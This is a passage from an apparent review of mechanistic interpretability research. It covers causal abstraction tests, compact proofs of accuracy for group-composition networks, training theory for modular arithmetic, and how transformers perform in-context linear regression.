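In causal scrubbing, researchers replace internal values with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and check that the network's behavior doesn't change. They can also use an interchange intervention, which replaces a value with a different one, and check whether the network gives the new answer that the explanation predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines this intervention with two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The network runs on the base, but a chosen internal part is set to the value it would have on the source.

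An algorithm might add three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* by first computing *S* = *x* + *y* and then adding *z*. We suspect that a network does the same and that a certain group of units holds *S*. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). On the source, *S* is 9. If we replace *S* with 9 while the algorithm runs on the base, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. If we are right about the network, it should also output 12 when we copy the units' values from the source run into the base run, although neither input adds up to 12. If the units held *y* + *z* instead, the network would output 1 + 12 = 13. If it didn't use them, it would still output 6.

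One pair of inputs may not be enough. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, *S* is again 9 and *y* + *z* is 11, so both accounts predict 12. The formal condition therefore covers every pair. Write N(*b*; *L* ← *s*) for the network's answer on base *b* when part *L* takes its value from source *s*, and A(*b*; *V* ← *s*) for the algorithm's answer when its variable *V* does the same. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network with respect to this variable if

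N(*b*; *L* ← *s*) = A(*b*; *V* ← *s*) for all *b* and *s*

The general theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention replaces some of these equations with fixed values. To compare two models, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of variables in the network and translates the group's values into the algorithm's. Some of the network's variables may have no counterpart. If τ translates the network's state and ω translates an intervention, the two models must satisfy

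τ(state of the network after intervention *i*) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

For the three-number sum, *i* sets the group of units to the values they have on the source, and ω(*i*) sets *S* to 9. The condition holds if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Under the grades of match set out at the start, a network that passes for one variable matches the algorithm in that intermediate quantity and uses it as the algorithm would. Testing all the variables together comes closer to showing a match in steps.

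The right alignment is hard to find because a quantity need not have units of its own. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a small model that stores two quantities in two units along axes turned by 20°. Each unit contains a mixture of both, so transplanting one unit would disturb both quantities. Turning the axes back separates them, so that each can be changed alone. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls having to guess the right alignment a clear limitation, since a researcher who tests the wrong one may miss an algorithm that is present. Researchers can avoid the search by training a network to give the right answers under interchange interventions. But they have then chosen the algorithm themselves, so its presence is not evidence of what the network would have discovered on its own.

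There are few places in the S5 networks to run such a test. Their single hidden layer adds together a contribution from each input permutation. Replacing the left permutation's whole contribution with that of another left permutation has the same effect as changing that input, so any accurate network would pass.

### Interventions on the S5 networks

Stander and colleagues designed other interventions, each to test a property of the coset units. They applied them to 128 networks and took the results as confirmation of their account. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the numbers modulo 53 are 0 alone and the whole group. Each coset is therefore either a single number or the whole group, so dividing the numbers into cosets can't help the network add them.

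| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of the left contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of the right contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 0 | 97.8% | 76.90% |
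| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The noise in the last three rows has a standard deviation of 1. It did more damage to the modular addition networks, which Wu and colleagues had trained for fewer steps, but every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both groups.

Stander and colleagues swapped the two embeddings because, in their account, one encodes right cosets and the other left cosets. But the order of multiplication matters in S5, so we would expect the swap to break any algorithm that multiplies permutations. The swap also broke the addition networks, where order doesn't matter, because the two embeddings had learned different weights.

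Flipping both signs and using the absolute value both test whether the *t*/2 terms in ReLU(*t*) = *t*/2 + |*t*|/2 cancel across the hidden units. If they do, only the |*t*|/2 terms affect the answer. Flipping both contributions then leaves the answer unchanged, because it changes *t* to −*t*, which has the same absolute value. Replacing the ReLU with |*t*| doubles the remaining terms, which widens the gap between the right answer and the others. In S5, this replacement lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

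Stander and colleagues listed this improvement as evidence for cosets over matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues' results remove that argument, since the same change lowered the loss of the addition networks from 0.071 to 0.0045. These results don't rule out McCracken and colleagues' looser idea of approximate cosets, proposed for modular addition, but the original account was about exact cosets.

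Wu and colleagues conclude that causal interventions may provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. If flipping both signs had destroyed accuracy, that would have been evidence against the coset account. An intervention would be more useful if the rival accounts predicted different results. For example, the coset account predicts that removing the active units for one coset should raise the scores of its 24 members relative to the other 96 candidates, while the matrix account doesn't require this pattern.

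### Compact proofs

A compact proof tests an explanation by assuming that the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would hurt performance most. If the network would still be right, the explanation is enough to guarantee its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They describe such a proof as a *pessimal ablation*, whereas other ablations set the unexplained parts to zero or to their average.

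Running the network on every input can always guarantee its accuracy without an explanation. For four numbers there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. An explanation should therefore be judged by how high an accuracy it guarantees and how much computation it saves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the first as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and the second as a measure of its simplicity, and notes that the method can grade mechanistic explanations however researchers found them.

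Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, which had an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. Their explanation was that each network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of detail.

Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. One shorter proof used the fact that attention only mixes the numbers it receives, so if the network is right on certain simplified sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. This proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer. Using the whole explanation reduced the number of operations to about 2²¹, but the best guarantee then fell to 70.2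 per cent because the parts that the explanation treated as negligible were not quite negligible.

The guaranteed bounds also tended to be higher in networks that fitted the explanation better, even when the proofs were equally long. This is evidence that the bound measures how faithful the explanation is. But even in the class of proofs with the clearest trend, measured fit explained only 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

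### Margin against error

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the S5 dispute. They wrote a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower limit on the network's accuracy. The limit must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower it but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

The verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For permutations *a* and *b*, let *s*(*c*) be the real network's score for candidate *c* and *s̃*(*c*) the idealised network's score. The verifier compares two quantities:

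margin = *s̃*(*ab*) − max *s̃*(*c*)

error = max |*s̃*(*c*) − *s*(*c*)| + *s̃*(*ab*) − *s*(*ab*)

Each maximum is over the wrong answers. If the margin is larger than the error, the real network must answer correctly. Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 10 and the highest-scoring wrong answer a score of 4, so the margin is 6. If no wrong answer's score is off by more than 2 and the right answer's score is at most 3 too high, the error is at most 5. The real network then gives the right answer a score of at least 7 and every wrong answer a score of at most 6. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the margin is larger than the error.

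Calculating the exact error for every pair would take as long as running the real network on all of them, so the verifier instead calculates an upper limit on the error from the differences between the two networks' weights and hidden values. An idealised network that gave the right answers by a very different method would therefore usually fail, because its hidden units would not resemble the real ones.

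The ρ-set account explains both earlier accounts in terms of sets of vectors that the irreps permute. Its verifier checks that the irreps do permute each set and that the set's units share a vector. If both hold, the idealised network has the same margin for all 14,400 products, so it only needs to be run once. The coset verifier builds its idealised network by averaging each unit's incoming values within each coset. The coset account doesn't specify how the units' values should combine, so the verifier has to assume the least favourable combination.

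Wu and colleagues ran both verifiers on 100 networks. The coset verifier could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any of them, because the error was always larger than the margin. The coset account also does not cover the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each candidate's score, which was large in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without a bias for this test, but the guarantee was still zero. They could not obtain a useful bound from the matrix account either.

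The ρ-set verifier guaranteed 50.4 per cent accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. It averaged 91.7 per cent on the 55 networks that fitted the account and almost zero on the 45 that did not. The verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every product. The saving is modest for S5, but it should grow with the size of the group, because the verifier's running time rises with the square of the group's size, while the time for checking every product rises with the cube.

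### What a failed bound means

A network with a guarantee of 0 per cent can still be accurate, and real accuracy in these experiments was 100 per cent on average. The guarantee also does not show that the explanation is false. The coset account correctly describes what most single units respond to, yet its verifier failed on every network. An explanation can fail because it is wrong, because it is right but incomplete, or because the verifier makes assumptions that are more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility for their coset verifier. Someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and no formal rule determines the best translation.

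Researchers can still use failures to decide where to look. Wu and colleagues found the networks that did not fit their account because the ρ-set verifier failed on them, although the units in those networks had passed the earlier tests for irreps and cosets.

A high guarantee is stronger evidence because the explanation must account for nearly everything that affects the answer. It does not rule out other explanations that could do as well.

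### Do these tests reach larger networks?

Researchers can ablate parts of language models, as in the GPT-2 experiments, but it is less clear how much the results reveal about larger models. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes it as an open question how reliable and complete automatic circuit-finding methods are in the largest models. In larger networks, components can combine in more ways, and a single output may depend on many attention heads across many layers.

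A model's size may not be the only obstacle to testing an explanation of it. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared language models with two kinds of attention on three tasks. The circuits were concentrated in one or two heads when groups of heads shared some of their weights, but spread over tens to hundreds when every head had its own. A compact circuit is easier to remove and test, though knowing where it is doesn't show which algorithm it implements.

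Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and that the poor scores were part of why the team abandoned interpretability research. Another commenter had applied causal scrubbing to modular addition and found that the explanation held up quite well. The method therefore doesn't reject every explanation, but its clearest successes are on small networks.

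Planted circuits can test the methods themselves, because the right answer is known. But the two compiled programs that Miller and colleagues examined are tiny, and a human-written program may be much tidier than anything training produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists more recent work, including a benchmark called MIB and a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues tried a circuit-tracing method on a simple known mechanism.

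Gross and colleagues found that small errors multiply in compact proofs when the worst has to be assumed about each of them. They simplified three of the matrices that determine attention, each with only a small error. When they assumed that these errors combined as badly as possible, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up in practice. As one remedy, they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

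Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a network's values at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If *ε* is the limit on the error at one layer, the limit at the next is

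*K* × *ε* + (error in predicting the next layer from the features)

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* were 2 at every layer, an initial error could grow about a thousandfold in ten layers.

The second term is small only if the features act independently. The researchers tested this in a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. At a typical hidden unit, the largest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the combined size of all the features' contributions. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80 per cent, but it also raised the crosscoder's error in reproducing the network's values by 20 per cent. The change made the features easier to use in a proof. The bounds were informative within single layers of hidden units, but the errors were still too large to guarantee anything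 about the whole model.

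## Why does training find these solutions, and does that predict new cases?

Small networks do modular addition using waves on circles, although adding the numbers, dividing and taking the remainder would give the same answers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* points out that training doesn't have to discover waves just because they can represent addition.

The data is part of the reason. Division with remainder depends on the usual order of the numbers, because it has to detect when a sum passes the modulus. A network that receives arbitrary symbols isn't given this order. If the modulus is prime, the table of sums doesn't reveal it either, because multiplying every number by 3, or by any other nonzero number, turns each correct sum into another correct sum. For modulus 59, there are 58 ways to number the symbols that fit the table equally well. A circle works with all of these numberings,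 and only its frequency changes. A network could still pick one numbering and count in that order, so we also need to know what training favours.

### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that add without any training. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For modulus *p* and frequency *k*, let *w* be 360° × *k*/*p*. A hidden unit with this frequency receives

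cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ are random. Its outgoing weight for a candidate answer *c* is cos(*wc* + φ + φ′). Squaring the input produces waves in 2*a*, 2*b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Multiplying these by the outgoing weight gives several terms, including

½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The phases cancel in this term, so all units with the same frequency contribute the same wave. Every other term keeps a random phase that differs from unit to unit, so these terms average out in a wide layer. If both numbers share an embedding, φ equals φ′, and the phases also cancel in the terms for 2*a* − *c* and 2*b* − *c*. These two terms produce the half-height peaks at twice each input in the idealised network that He and colleagues analysed.

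Gromov's network uses every frequency. For modulus 7 there are three frequencies, and adding their cosines gives the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

Gromov then trained networks on about half of the sums modulo 97. The training used plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It produced similar waves without weight decay, and the outgoing phases were close to the sum of the incoming ones. The trained phases cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases do, so these networks needed fewer hidden units than the handwritten network.

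### The largest margin

For a single sum, the right answer's lead is its score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest lead over all sums. Doubling every weight in Gromov's network would multiply all the scores by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same total size.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. If such a network has at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden units and the largest possible margin on the full table, then each unit has a single frequency, its outgoing phase is the sum of its incoming phases, and the network uses all (*p* − 1)/2 frequencies. Gromov's weights follow the same pattern.

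The proof starts from the average lead over all sums and all wrong answers, which is at least as large as the smallest lead. To find each hidden unit's contribution to this average, we split its two lists of incoming weights and its list of outgoing weights into waves. When the phases match, each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in the three lists. A unit with all its strength in one frequency contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If its strength is split equally between two frequencies, each has strength 0.71 in every list, and the total is only 2 × 0.71³ = 0.71.

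The same calculation shows why counting is at a disadvantage. Suppose a unit's incoming weights rise steadily from 0 to *p* − 1, as they would if the unit responded to the ordinary size of a number. These weights mix all frequencies, so even with the best outgoing weights, the unit contributes only about 63 per cent as much as a single-frequency unit of the same size.

The remaining step is to make the smallest lead equal to the average lead, which requires all wrong answers to score the same. With all three frequencies for modulus 7, they do, and the right answer leads by 3.5. If the network used only frequencies 1 and 2, each with 1.5 times the weight, the right answer would still score 3, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.6, so the smallest lead would fall to 2.4.

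Real networks break several of these assumptions. Most use ReLU, learn from only part of the table, and stop training before they reach the largest margin. The theorem also measures a network's size by adding up the cubes of its units' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. Because a unit's contribution grows with the cube of its size, weight decay favors a few large units over many small ones. The theorem predicts that networks use every frequency. This holds for networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which are closest to the theorem's, but not for transformers.

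The shape of the waves can also differ. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks learned incoming weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. The outgoing phase still matched the sum of the incoming phases, even when so many training answers were wrong that the networks never generalised. The ReLU networks trained by He and colleagues learned almost perfect cosines modulo 23, so ReLU does not always lead to square waves.

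There is some evidence that training moves towards large margins. In *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues found that gradient descent tended to increase the margin even without weight decay. They also proved that largest-margin solutions, under a different measure of size, generalise from roughly *p*^(5/3) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The full table has *p*² sums, so the share that suffices shrinks as the modulus *p* grows.

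### How a unit settles on one frequency

The margin theorem describes where training might end, but not how it gets there. He and colleagues studied that process for modular addition. While all scores are still close to zero, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the average lead, so each unit changes almost independently of the others. Each unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows in each of the unit's three lists at a rate set by the product of its strengths in the other two, so a frequency that is twice as strong in both grows four times as fast. A small initial advantage therefore compounds until one frequency dominates the unit. He and colleagues call this a *lottery ticket* mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

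In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He and colleagues extended the result to every finite group. They proved that each hidden unit ends up with a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if the two differ) with probability 1 over the random starting weights. On the simplified loss, training can also stop at other points, but these are either unstable saddle points or points reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

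The theorem applies under the following conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer that squares its inputs, with separate weights for the left and right input.
- It trains on the complete table in infinitely small steps.
- Each list of weights keeps a fixed length, and the scores are small.
- The average lead replaces the true loss.

He and colleagues show that, for any fixed training time, the true and simplified losses lead to similar weights if the initial scores are small enough. But the theorem describes what happens as training time goes to infinity, so strictly it covers only the simplified loss.

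For irreps with larger matrices, the theorem also predicts the form of each unit's weights. With real matrices, the left input contributes *u* · ρ(*a*)*v*, the right input contributes *v* · ρ(*b*)*u*′, and the outgoing weight is *u* · ρ(*c*)*u*′, apart from signs and scale. Wu and colleagues found this form in networks trained on permutations. However, the theorem allows *u*, *v* and *u*′ to be any vectors, so it doesn't explain why training produces vectors that the irrep permutes among themselves, which makes the units respond to cosets.

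The theorem also doesn't imply that the units together give the right answers. He and colleagues proved that they do for very wide networks and commutative groups in which only the trivial irrep is its own conjugate, such as addition with an odd modulus. In that setting, both inputs share their weights, and every frequency is equally likely to become dominant in a unit. For noncommutative groups, they rely on experiments.

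They also leave open what happens when a network trains on only part of the table, as it does in grokking. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the delay before the network generalises. Early in training, a network behaves almost as if its hidden features were fixed. The paper proves that during this period, a network that treats all symbols alike can generalise well only if it trains on at least a constant fraction of the table.

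### Which features come first

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, derived an order in which features should appear. Their networks receive *k* group elements and have to predict the product. Each element's input is a rearranged copy of one fixed list of numbers, called the encoding. Hidden units start near zero, and those that become active first learn the irrep with the largest value of

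(strength of the irrep in the encoding)^(*k*+1) / (*Cd*)^((*k*−1)/2)

Here *d* is the size of the irrep's matrices, and *C* is 1 for real irreps and 2 for the others. Once the network has learned that irrep, the next units move to the remaining irrep with the highest value. In modular addition of two numbers, a frequency that is twice as strong in the encoding has eight times the value.

The derivation assumes starting weights that shrink towards zero, a polynomial in place of the ReLU, squared error, and training on all sequences. The encoding must average to zero and give no two irreps the same value. Marchetti and colleagues also assume that units stay with their irrep after becoming active, which they observed in experiments but did not prove.

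If all irreps are equally strong in the encoding, the network learns those with smaller matrices first. When the task is to multiply two permutations of five objects, the formula gives the sign irrep twice the value of the four-dimensional standard irrep, and with five permutations it gives 16 times the value. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the smaller gap is why Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks multiplied only two permutations, had trouble seeing a fixed order. But those networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the sign-standard irrep, even though the formula gives both the same value.

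In wide networks trained on permutations of four objects, however, He and colleagues found that irreps with larger matrices occupied more of the hidden units, because random initial weights of a fixed length contain more of those irreps. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns the order in which irreps appear and the second concerns how many units they occupy. Together they show that a prediction about which irreps a network learns depends on how training starts.

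### Multiplying by adding logarithms

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a cyclic group under multiplication, so they are all powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, each is a power of 3, and its exponent is called its *discrete logarithm*. Multiplying two numbers adds their discrete logarithms, so the task is equivalent to modular addition. The theory therefore predicts waves here too, once we order the numbers by discrete logarithm.

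| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm with base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 3 by 5 modulo 7, we add their logarithms, 1 and 5. The total is 6, which is 0 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 0 is 1. This is correct because 15 is 1 modulo 7. On a clock with six positions, 3 lies at 60° and 5 at 300°, and their angles add up to a full turn.

Gromov found that networks could learn modular multiplication, but he had no formula for the weights. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*. They replaced each nonzero number with its logarithm and gave zero, which has no logarithm, its own hidden unit. They also trained a network to multiply modulo 97 and found that its weights, arranged by logarithm, became more wave-like as the network learned to generalise.

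*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the same pattern in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, built and trained with the settings Nanda and colleagues used for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding contained all frequencies about equally, as earlier researchers had found for transformers trained on this task. With the numbers ordered by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. In that order, 496 of the 512 hidden units had more than 85 per cent of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Nguyen reports the same mechanism for ten primes and for about 80 per cent of the random starting weights tried with modulus 113.

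The prediction succeeded, but the test was not demanding. Nguyen left out zero, so for the network the task was identical to addition modulo 112. The network also only needed to learn a suitable position for each of 112 symbols, so it didn't have to calculate logarithms.

Nguyen's evidence is correlational and doesn't establish how the network combines the positions, so it can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. The four frequencies suggest a causal test. Three of them are even, and on their circles every number *c* shares its position with 113 − *c*, because the logarithms of the two numbers differ by 56. Only the fourth, frequency 47, separates the two numbers. If the explanation is right, removing that frequency should make the network confuse 2 with 111, 3 with 110, and so on.

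### When multiplication can't be undone

With a composite modulus, multiplication is no longer a group operation. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so we can't recover the first number from the product. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied moduli that are products of distinct primes, mainly 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. The theorems on training don't cover this case.

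Chen and colleagues sort the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. For these moduli, each class is a group with its own identity. Modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form one class, and 6 is its identity because multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged. The inverse of 12 in this group is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. They propose that the network first identifies the class of the product and then uses these inverses to compare the candidates in that class. For 4 × 3, the candidate 12 passes because multiplying the product by the inverse of 12 gives 4 × 3 × 3, which is the identity, 6, modulo 15.

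They tested the formula for the second step on one network's logits:

| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Numbers in the class | Variation in logits explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 86.8% |
| 33 | 4 | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 99.4% |

The fit is worst for the two largest classes, which contain 120 of the 165 numbers. The smallest class in the table has only two candidates, so the formula only has to predict a constant lead for the right one, and its near-perfect fit there means little. These comparisons include only candidates from the correct class, so they don't test how the network finds the class. The evidence for that step is that one attention head's weights change from class to class, while the other three heads show finer patterns. Chen and colleagues call their evidence "only correlational".

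The computation also has a more familiar description. By the Chinese remainder theorem, one can multiply modulo 165 by multiplying the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately. A number's class shows which of its remainders are zero, and the nonzero remainders can be multiplied by adding their discrete logarithms. Chen and colleagues found that larger classes reuse the frequencies of smaller ones, as we would expect if the network treats the three primes separately.

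### Tasks that training doesn't solve

The theory should also predict failures. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that, modulo a prime, networks generalise when the answer can be computed by relabelling each input, adding the results, and relabelling the sum. This includes *a*² + *b*², where the relabelling squares each number, and multiplication, where it takes logarithms. It excludes most formulas that mix addition and multiplication, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, which Power and colleagues' networks only memorised. Doshi and colleagues have not proved the conjecture, but their training experiments fit it.

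Networks can represent such formulas despite the failures. Doshi and colleagues built a network by hand that computes them, with one part for each product and another that adds the results.

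## Which algorithm does a transformer use for regression in context?

The difference between what a network can represent and what training finds also matters for in-context learning, where a transformer learns a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers have proved that transformers can express several textbook methods for fitting a line to such examples. They have also compared the outputs of trained transformers with those of each method, and some have examined weights and internal values to see what the layers compute. These three kinds of evidence don't all support the same method.

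### Fitting a line from a prompt

The standard task comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). Each prompt has its own hidden rule, a random list of 20 weights. An input *x* is a list of 20 random numbers, and its answer *y* is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight. Inputs and answers alternate in the prompt, and the network has to predict the answer to each new input from the pairs before it. If inputs were single numbers, the rule would be the slope of a line through the origin. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) would give a slope of 2, so the answer to 3 would be 6.

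Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on such prompts and compared it with least squares, the textbook method that chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error. Least squares recovers the rule exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of about 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

The network could not have done this by looking up a rule it saw in training. It had seen 32 million rules, but even the best of them for each test prompt would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well, although the best of those would give an error of about 0.5.

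### One layer as one gradient step

To find the slope *w*, gradient descent on the squared error starts with a guess and repeats

*w* ← *w* − *s* Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *xᵢ*

Here *s* is the step size, and the sum runs over the examples. For (1, 2) and (2, 4), one step of size 0.1 from *w* = 0 gives *w* = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 3, half the right answer of 6.

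A single attention layer can make the same prediction, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed. Their layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, the function that turns the weights in standard attention into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each position in the prompt holds an input together with its answer. The layer multiplies the new input *x* by each earlier input to get a weight for that example, and then adds up the answers with these weights:

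prediction = *s* Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

This is exactly the prediction after one gradient step from zero. For an input of 3, the two examples get weights of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum of the answers is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3.

The layer can also subtract the step's prediction from each example's answer. With a slope of 1, the examples become (1, 1) and (2, 2). If a second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders, it adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Two gradient steps give the same prediction, since the slope after the second step is 1.5. A stack of layers can therefore perform gradient descent without storing a slope.

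Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single layers on prompts with ten examples and ten numbers in each input. Doubling one of a layer's matrices and halving another leaves its output unchanged, so different weights can produce the same results. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the trained weights visibly matched the handwritten ones. A layer that used the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times in a row, with its updates scaled down, its error fell at the same rate as gradient descent's.

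Matching weights are much better evidence than matching outputs, since they determine every step of the calculation. But a single linear-attention layer can implement few other algorithms. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) that one gradient step gives the lowest possible error for such a layer on this kind of data. The result therefore reflects the limits of one layer, and we can't assume that deeper transformers take several gradient steps.

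The best single step also depends on the inputs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that if inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer uses a different step size for each direction. This is called preconditioning. With *n* examples, the step size for a direction with variance *v* is proportional to

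1 / ((*n* + 1)*v*/*n* + *V*/*n*)

where *V* is the total variance over all directions. With ten examples and two directions of variance 1 and 0.1, the step is 5.5 times as large in the second direction. With very many examples it would be ten times as large, which would fully compensate for the difference in variance. The *V*/*n* term makes the steps more cautious when there are few examples. When all directions have the same variance, as in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the formula gives plain gradient descent.

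### Deeper networks do more than repeat the step

One gradient step can't explain how the 12-layer transformer that Garg and colleagues trained does regression. They compared it with a method that estimates the rule by multiplying each input by its answer and averaging the results. This is equivalent to one gradient step from zero, and its error was far larger than the transformer's.

The multi-layer linear-attention networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant they call GD++ described the networks well. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also shrinks the inputs, most strongly in the directions where they are largest. For example, if the squared inputs add up to 1 in one direction and 4 in another, gradient descent is slow because a step small enough for the second direction is too small for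 the first. GD++ multiplies the inputs in each direction by 1 − γ times that direction's total. With γ = 0.1, it multiplies them by 0.9 and 0.6, so the totals become 0.81 and 1.44. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, and the next gradient step works better in both directions.

A two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers matched GD++ in its predictions, and its weights could be averaged with handwritten ones without raising the error. A five-layer network with separate weights in each layer also made almost the same predictions as GD++, once von Oswald and colleagues had fitted a step size and a value of γ for each layer. But averaging its weights with handwritten ones raised the error. They suspect that their correction for rescaling was too simple for deeper networks. Without a better correction, the evidence that the five-layer network uses GD++ comes mainly from its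 predictions.

Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks five times. Each time, the weights converged to preconditioned gradient descent, with step sizes inversely proportional to the variance in each direction, and clearly did not match plain gradient descent. However, the researchers had fixed most of the weights in advance so that the networks could only implement some form of preconditioned gradient descent, and training chose only the preconditioning. When the researchers freed more of the weights, the networks also learned to transform the inputs, as in GD++, and took larger steps in later layers. The researchers' theorems for deeper networks show that training can stop at such solutions, but not that these are the best or only ones.

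### Predictions that match least squares

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied standard transformers with softmax attention and compared them with a longer list of methods. One was ridge regression, which favours small weights. For a single slope, its formula is

*w* = Σ *xᵢyᵢ* / (Σ *xᵢ*² + λ)

Ridge regression with λ = 0 is least squares. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope is 10/(5 + λ), which is 2 when λ is 0 and 1.67 when λ is 1.

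Their main network had 16 layers and received inputs of eight numbers. Its predictions closely matched those of least squares, even with fewer than eight examples, when many rules fit the prompt perfectly. Least squares then gives the rule with the smallest weights, and the network's predictions were consistent with that rule. When the researchers added random noise to the answers, the network's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and the best-fitting λ rose with the noise. At each noise level, this λ was the theoretically optimal value, the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden weights.

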